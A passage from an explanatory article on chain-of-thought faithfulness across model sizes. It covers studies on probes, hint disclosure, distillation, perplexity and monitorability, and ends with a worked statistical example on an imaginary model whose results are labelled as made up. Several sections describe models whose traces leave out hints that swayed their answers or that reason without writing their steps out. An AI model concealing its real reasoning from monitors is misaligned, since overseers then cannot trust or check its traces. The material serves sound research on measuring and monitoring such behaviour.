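| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 88.0% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. For the 671-billion-parameter model, it was accurate almost from the start and then levelled off. The gap between the probe and the reader was also smaller for the smaller models, especially in the first half. Boppana and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less performative because they find the same questions harder, so they have to do more of their reasoning in the trace.

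This is good evidence against the idea that small models generally decide first and explain later, but the trend with size is less regular than it appears from the averages. For the 7B, 14B and 32B models, the probe's accuracy stayed flat for most of the trace and rose late. The probes failed on most layers of the 14B model, possibly because of problems in training them, so comparisons in the middle of the size range are unreliable. The models also differ in training, because all but the largest learned from DeepSeek-R1's output.

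The gap between probe and reader closed fastest for DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, so its text revealed the answer soonest after the trace began. Whether it counts as more or less faithful than a small model therefore depends partly on whether you measure the gap at the start or how long it lasts.

An unpredictable answer can also come from uncertainty rather than careful reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that is unsure might argue for B on one run and C on the next, and no probe could predict which. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer would normally help distinguish the two cases, but this worked poorly for the smallest models, probably because they had seen nothing like such an abrupt ending in training. The researchers left GPQA out of the size comparison because the smaller models found it too hard and their answers concentrated on particular options.

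### Models of the same size, trained differently

All four smaller models in that comparison were distilled, so it can't show how much their training matters. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters and three kinds of training, on five multiple-choice tests of common sense, analytical reasoning and science. Earlier work had found that traces add little accuracy on most of these tests. The table shows how often the answer after a trace differed from the answer before it, averaged over models and tests.

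| Training | Models | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama 8B | 25% |
| Reasoning, with reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | 24% |
| Distilled from a reasoning model | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65% |

The instruction-tuned and distilled models come in the same sizes, so size can't explain why one group changed its answers more than twice as often as the other. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned to apply R1's step-by-step procedures to many kinds of question. These models also weren't trained on human preferences, so there was less pressure for their traces to please a reader.

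The instruction-tuned models often matched the distilled models' final accuracy while relying much less on a trace. The distilled models began with less certainty, and many of their changes corrected a wrong first answer. That first answer may be misleadingly bad, though, because a model that has learned to reason before every answer may do poorly when it has to answer at once, as Boppana and colleagues' smallest models did when interrupted. Some of the 65 percent could therefore reflect an unfamiliar prompt.

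Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of the trace. For instruction-tuned models, it usually stayed flat, except on harder tests such as GPQA. For distilled models, it often rose sharply near the end, frequently at the last step. The researchers infer that these models needed the whole trace to reach their answers. But the conclusion usually appears in the last step, and Garcia's experiments showed that small models readily copy a stated answer, so the earlier steps may have mattered less than the researchers infer.

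They then added hints to the questions, either attributed to a professor or placed in metadata, and examined the answers that changed to match. In the small distilled models, traces that never cited the hint as a reason still made the hinted option steadily more probable. In the reasoning models, the hinted option often had a high probability before the trace began and kept it throughout, even when the trace did cite the hint. Whether a trace cites the hint is therefore not a reliable sign of how much the trace influenced the answer.

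This matters when comparing model sizes, because a model could rank well on influence and badly on disclosure. Size seems a poor guide to disclosure too, since Young concluded that a model's training predicts disclosure better than its parameter count does.

### Better prediction, less need to write

If larger models rely less on their traces because they know more, the same should happen whenever a model improves, whether or not it gets bigger. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

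$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A model that gives each of these tokens a probability of 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each 50 percent has a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out their steps. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. A separate post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), gives further evidence for the link between perplexity and this ability, and argues that AI developers should publish measurements of both.

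Larger models usually have lower perplexity than smaller ones trained on the same data, so this result fits the right arm of Lanham and colleagues' V-shaped curve. It also suggests that parameter count is the wrong thing to look at. Recent small models that match much larger ones may depend less on their traces than older models of the same size.

OpenAI's study is about *monitorability*, or how well an observer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The researchers treat a model's ability to reason without a trace as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because some traces are informative even when the model doesn't need them.

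There is also some evidence that a smaller model can be easier to monitor than a larger one of the same ability. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this is sometimes true when the smaller model reasons for longer, which takes more compute. Longer traces were typically more monitorable in their tests, so the extra reasoning may account for much of the benefit.

### How small models can settle both early and late

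These results seem to conflict with Cox and colleagues' finding that small models choose their answers early. For example, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers to anachronism questions were almost perfectly predictable before it wrote its reasoning trace. In Boppana and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a probe on a distilled version of a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size started with near-chance accuracy.

Cox and colleagues used two-option questions of one narrow type at a time, whereas MMLU questions have four options and cover a much wider range of topics. A model may recognise immediately that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, but many MMLU questions are difficult for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even in Cox and colleagues' tests, prediction was much worse on logical deduction.

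The models were also trained differently. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models kept about three-quarters of their answers, while distilled models changed most of theirs. Cox and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the other study was distilled. Either difference could explain the conflict, and probing instruction-tuned and distilled versions of the same model on the same questions would help separate them.

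Small reasoning models don't always work out their exam answers in the trace. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer never changed on more than half of its MMLU-Pro questions. This doesn't contradict Boppana and colleagues, because Qwen3-4B is more than twice as large as the 1.5-billion-parameter model and was trained differently.

### Difficulty, training and size

A possible explanation for the conflicting results is that a trace matters most on questions the model can't answer directly but can work out in writing. On easier questions, it can answer without the trace. On harder ones, the trace doesn't help, and the model may guess or favor a particular answer letter. A larger model would then rely on its trace less than a small one does for a question like 7 × 8, but might rely on it more for a problem the small model can't solve.

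The best support comes from varying difficulty within the same model. In the addition experiment, models gave the same answer with and without a trace more often on easier sums. DeepSeek-R1's internal signal indicated its answer well before its text did on MMLU but not on GPQA, and instruction-tuned models showed more movement during their traces on GPQA than on most other tests. Small models also followed inserted errors more often on subjects they found harder. Only the addition experiment isolates difficulty well, because GPQA and MMLU also differ in the kind of thinking they require.

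The evidence on training is also fairly strong, and it includes more than the contrast between distilled and instruction-tuned models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports an experiment that added a training stage rewarding traces for being informative about the model's own output. The added stage made traces more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose traces nobody had deliberately made worse. A model's size doesn't change during such training, so the improvement can't come from extra parameters.

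Some results don't fit well with the idea that relative difficulty decides how much a model relies on its trace. If it did, the model size that relies on the trace most should be larger for harder problems. Bentham and colleagues looked for this shift in the Llama 2 models, but the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most on both two-digit and three-digit addition. They could easily have missed a shift, because they had only three sizes, with a large jump from 13 to 70 billion. The similar results for the 7B, 14B and 32B distilled models on MMLU are harder to explain away, because the 32B model should find those questions easier than the smaller models do and settle on an answer sooner.

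None of these comparisons rules out an effect of size itself. To test for one, researchers could give models of different sizes the same kind of training, then choose questions for each model so that all the models have the same accuracy without a trace and improve by the same amount with one. If the smaller models' answers still depended less on their traces, or their traces still disclosed fewer hints, the difference would be much harder to explain by question difficulty or training.

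## A worked measurement on one small model

Comparing models of different sizes requires measuring each one in the same way, but few studies run all the main tests on one model. This example runs them on an imaginary 3-billion-parameter model that answers 400 four-option questions. The model's results are made up, but the guidance and the results from named studies are real.

With a trace, the model gets 232 of the 400 questions right, or 58 percent. The table shows its results on three tests, each with a control that measures how many answers would have changed for reasons other than the one being tested.

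| Question | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need its trace? | Its direct answer matches its answer after a trace on 280 of 400 questions | Its answers after two separate traces match on 320 of 400 |
| Can a false trace sway it? | An argument for another option changes 139 of 232 correct answers | A paraphrase of its own trace changes 12 of 232 |
| Does it disclose a hint? | A hint moves 90 of 200 answers, and 27 of those traces mention it | A rerun without the hint moves 14 of 200 to the same option |

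### Does the model need its trace?

The model answers each question once directly and twice with a trace. Its direct answer differs from its first traced answer on 30 percent of questions. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because a model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers on two identical runs. The two traced answers differ on 20 percent of questions, which leaves about 10 points to attribute to the trace. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar control, called a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find.

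Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working out the uncertainty of such a comparison from the difference on each question. Suppose there are 80 questions where the two traced answers match but the direct answer differs (b), and 40 where the direct answer matches the first traced answer but the second doesn't (c). With n = 400 questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{120 - 4}}{400} \approx 0.027$$

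The 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 15 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Treating the two match rates as unrelated would give a slightly wider interval, from 4 to 16 points.

The direct answers have to come from the same kind of random sampling as the traced ones. Suppose a model picks b 80 percent of the time and c 20 percent, whether or not it writes a trace. A sampled direct answer will then match a sampled traced answer 68 percent of the time. If you always take the most probable letter as the direct answer, it will match a sampled traced answer 80 percent of the time, which could hide a real effect of the trace.

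Letter bias can also make answers match. This test therefore shuffles the options on every run and compares the text of the chosen options, not their letters. A model that always answers A will then give matching answers only about a quarter of the time, with or without a trace. The other two tests keep the order fixed because traces and hints refer to options by letter.

How you remove the trace also matters. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used two methods. The first replaced the trace with an ellipsis but left the reasoning in the prompt's solved examples. The second also removed the reasoning from the examples and told the model to give only an answer. The first is probably easier for the model, because it can still learn from the examples how to approach the task. A study should report which method it used.

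The 10 points measure how far having a trace shifts the model's answers overall, not how much each trace determines its own answer. Suppose 60 percent of a model's traces support b, the rest support c, and its direct answers split the same way. The model would score zero on this test even if every trace completely determined the answer that followed.

### Can a false trace sway it?

In the second test, another language model rewrites the trace behind each of the 232 correct answers so that it supports a randomly chosen wrong option. The small model then answers again, and changes 139 of its answers, or 60 percent.

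*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a good method for rewriting the traces. GPT-5 first cut each trace before any remark that revealed the conclusion. It then made the smallest edits that would imply the opposite answer, such as adding a "not", without stating that answer. This matters for small models because they readily copy a stated answer. With four options, the measurement should also include how many of the 139 answers changed to the option that the new trace supports. If they were spread over all three wrong options, the rewriting may only have confused the model.

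As a control, the same rewriting model writes a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but also gives the small model unfamiliar wording. The paraphrase changes 12 answers, or 5 percent, which leaves about 55 percentage points that come from the false trace's argument.

Some of the 232 correct answers must be correct by chance, and those would be easy to change. If the model can reliably answer 176 questions and guesses at random on the other 224, it will get about 56 of those right, for a total of 232. Even if the false traces changed all 56 correct guesses, they would also have changed 83 of the 176 reliable answers, or 47 percent, so guessing can't explain most of the result.

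For a single percentage like this, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval is 53 to 66 percent for the false traces and 3 to 9 percent for the paraphrases.

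The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, p ± 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula fails when no answers change, because its interval then has zero width. In several of the comparisons in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, removing the trace changed none of 50 answers. The Wilson interval for that result runs from 0 to 7 percent.

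### Does it disclose a hint?

For the third test, the researchers take 200 of the questions and add a professor's opinion favouring a wrong option the model hadn't chosen. The model switches to that option on 90 of them. Only 27 of the 90 traces mention the professor, so the disclosure rate is 30 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 22 to 40 percent.

Some of those 90 answers would have moved anyway. When the model answers the 200 questions again without the hint, 14 answers move to the same option, so about 76 of the 90 moves are beyond chance. With this correction, the disclosure rate is at most 36 percent (27 of 76), since some of the 27 mentions may belong to answers that moved by chance.

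The 14 is also uncertain, with an interval of about 8 to 23 answers. That range would put the corrected rate between 33 and 40 percent, before allowing for uncertainty in the 27. Together, these figures make it very unlikely that the model discloses the hint in most cases.

A model can change its answer on a rerun even without a hint. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), a hint appeared to change many of a Llama model's wrong answers, but the model solved 59 percent of those problems when it tried again without the hint. Only 47 of the 185 problems stayed unsolved in both of two reruns. Young ran each question just once without a hint, with random sampling turned off. Miller advises against using that setting just to reduce noise, because it can change the model's behaviour. The setting also makes a rerun much less informative, since the model will usually repeat its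 answer even when its two leading options are almost tied. In that case, adding a sentence that doesn't favour any option would be a better control.

With enough computing, you can replace the single rerun with a proper estimate for each question. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested hints on three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, sampling 500 traces per question and condition for two of them and 200 for the third. It also chose questions so that, without a hint, the models picked the target option anywhere from almost never to almost always. This lets you measure how much a hint raises the chance of picking an option, even one the model already favoured. The imaginary experiment takes far less computing because it needs only 2,064 answers in total, but you can't learn much from it about any one question.

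### Checking the judge

The 27 mentions depend on who reads the traces. Young recommends applying at least two methods of judging to the same traces, publishing the exact instructions and reporting the range of results. Raw agreement between two judges can be misleading. On the professor hint, two of Young's methods agreed on 56.5 percent of traces, but one found disclosure in 97.3 percent and the other in 53.9 percent. Two judges with those habits would agree 53.7 percent of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

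$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two judges' agreement on that hint was close to the level expected by chance.

A second judge can't tell you which one is right, so a person has to read some traces. Suppose two people read all 90 and settle on the 27 mentions, while an automatic judge flags 33. The judge found 24 of the 27 real mentions, a *sensitivity* of 0.889. It correctly passed over 54 of the other 63 traces, a *specificity* of 0.857. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two figures to correct a judge's raw rate:

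$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{raw rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.367 + 0.857 - 1}{0.889 + 0.857 - 1} \approx 0.30$$

The correction has to return 30 percent here, because the judge's error rates come from the same 90 traces. It becomes useful when the judge labels thousands of other traces that nobody checks. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a raw rate of 30 percent and a somewhat less accurate judge, an interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 hand-labelled cases. For an experiment with 90 moved answers, reading every trace by hand is easier.

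A judge may also work for one model but not for the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw marks of one judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 21.8 points. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. These judges assessed correctness, but the same could happen with disclosure. If a judge struggled with a small model's clumsier traces, it could make that model look less faithful than a large one when it isn't.

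### How many questions are enough

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions. In its simplest form, for a paired comparison, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, v}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference you want to detect and v is the variance of the difference on each question. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. In the first test, v is about 0.29, so detecting a 10-point effect takes about 230 questions and a 5-point effect about 910. With 400 questions, the smallest effect you could reliably detect is about 7.5 points. If the trace had accounted for only 3 points, this experiment would probably have missed it, so an inconclusive result would not be evidence that the trace had no effect.

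Running each question several times and averaging the results lowers v. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models can only detect a difference of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports standard errors of 1.3 to 3.2 points for paired differences in accuracy on 150 questions, for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so a gap of 5 points may be noise even with pairing.

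Repeated runs don't count as extra questions, though. If you ask 400 questions five times each and calculate the interval as if you had asked 2,000 questions, it will be too narrow.

Disclosure is the hardest of the three to measure precisely because only answers that the hint moves count toward it. Narrowing its interval to plus or minus 5 points would require about 320 such answers. The hint moves 45 percent of this model's answers, so that would take more than 700 questions.

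### Adding soundness and calibration

None of these tests shows whether the reasoning is sound, so the researchers pick 60 traces at random from the 232 that led to correct answers. Following *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, they check whether each trace contains a false premise and whether its conclusion would follow if its premises were true.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
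|---|---|---|
| No false premise | 36 | 5 |
| At least one false premise | 15 | 4 |

Of the 60 traces, 24 (40 percent) are unsound, with a confidence interval of 29 to 53 percent. The 15 in the lower left could still be faithful, but the 9 on the right are more suspicious because their stated reasons don't lead to the answer. If a language model does the marking, running it twice shows only whether it is consistent. GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict on both runs 92 percent of the time for false premises and 89.5 percent of the time for whether the conclusion followed, but it could have repeated its mistakes.

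The 280 questions where the direct and traced answers match give the best comparison of calibration, because accuracy is the same in both conditions. Suppose 179 of those answers, or 64 percent, are right. The model's average letter probability is 68 percent when it answers directly and 93 percent after a trace, so the trace widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4 points to 29.

### Reading the results together

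The first two results are compatible. The model can usually answer from the question alone, but a false trace supporting another option changes most of its correct answers. The anachronism results in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* fit together in the same way.

The third result makes this more worrying because a hint moves nearly half of the answers, and the traces usually present the new answer as if it followed from the subject matter. Since the model follows arguments so readily, the hint may work partly through the trace, as Zaman and Srivastava's results suggest for other small models. Causal mediation analysis on the 63 traces that don't mention the hint could test this if the researchers first removed any stated answer.

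Other combinations would mean something different. If a model needs its trace but ignores false ones, it probably works out the answer as it writes and corrects errors along the way. If it needs its trace and also follows false ones, its answer depends heavily on the trace, including any mistakes in it. A model that neither needs its trace nor follows a false one is probably answering directly from the question, and its trace contributes little to the answer.

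A model can use a trace it doesn't need, so we can't conclude that 70 percent of this model's traces are post-hoc. Another model rewrote the traces for the second test, so that test doesn't show that this model's own traces produced 60 percent of its answers. Leaving out a hint isn't evidence that the model meant to hide it, and the model might disclose a different hint more often.

The figures also don't support conclusions about small models in general, since there is no larger model to compare with, and they can't show whether any particular trace is faithful. Averaging the three percentages into a single faithfulness score would combine measurements of different things on different sets of questions, and it would hide the most useful finding, which is that the percentages differ.

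### When only the text is available

Many models are available only through a service that returns text, not probabilities or activations. The first and third tests still work, because they only need the model to answer questions. The soundness check, pairs of opposite questions, and calibration based on stated confidence or on agreement between runs also work. The second test works only if the service lets you write the beginning of the model's reply. Pasting a false trace into the user's message isn't equivalent, because the model may treat a user's argument differently from its own.

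Tests of simulatability also need only text. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) calls the model that makes the predictions the simulator. The researchers chose at random whether each cue added to a question pointed to the right or the wrong answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed by assuming that cues are always misleading. The simulator sometimes gave different predictions for the same text, so when it wrote no trace of its own, the researchers used the majority of three predictions.

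You can do much less with only a saved set of questions, traces and answers. You can still check whether the steps are sound, whether they lead to the stated answer, and whether the model used a number other than the one it wrote. If a question contains a hint, you can see whether the trace mentions it, but you have to run the model again to tell whether the hint changed the answer.
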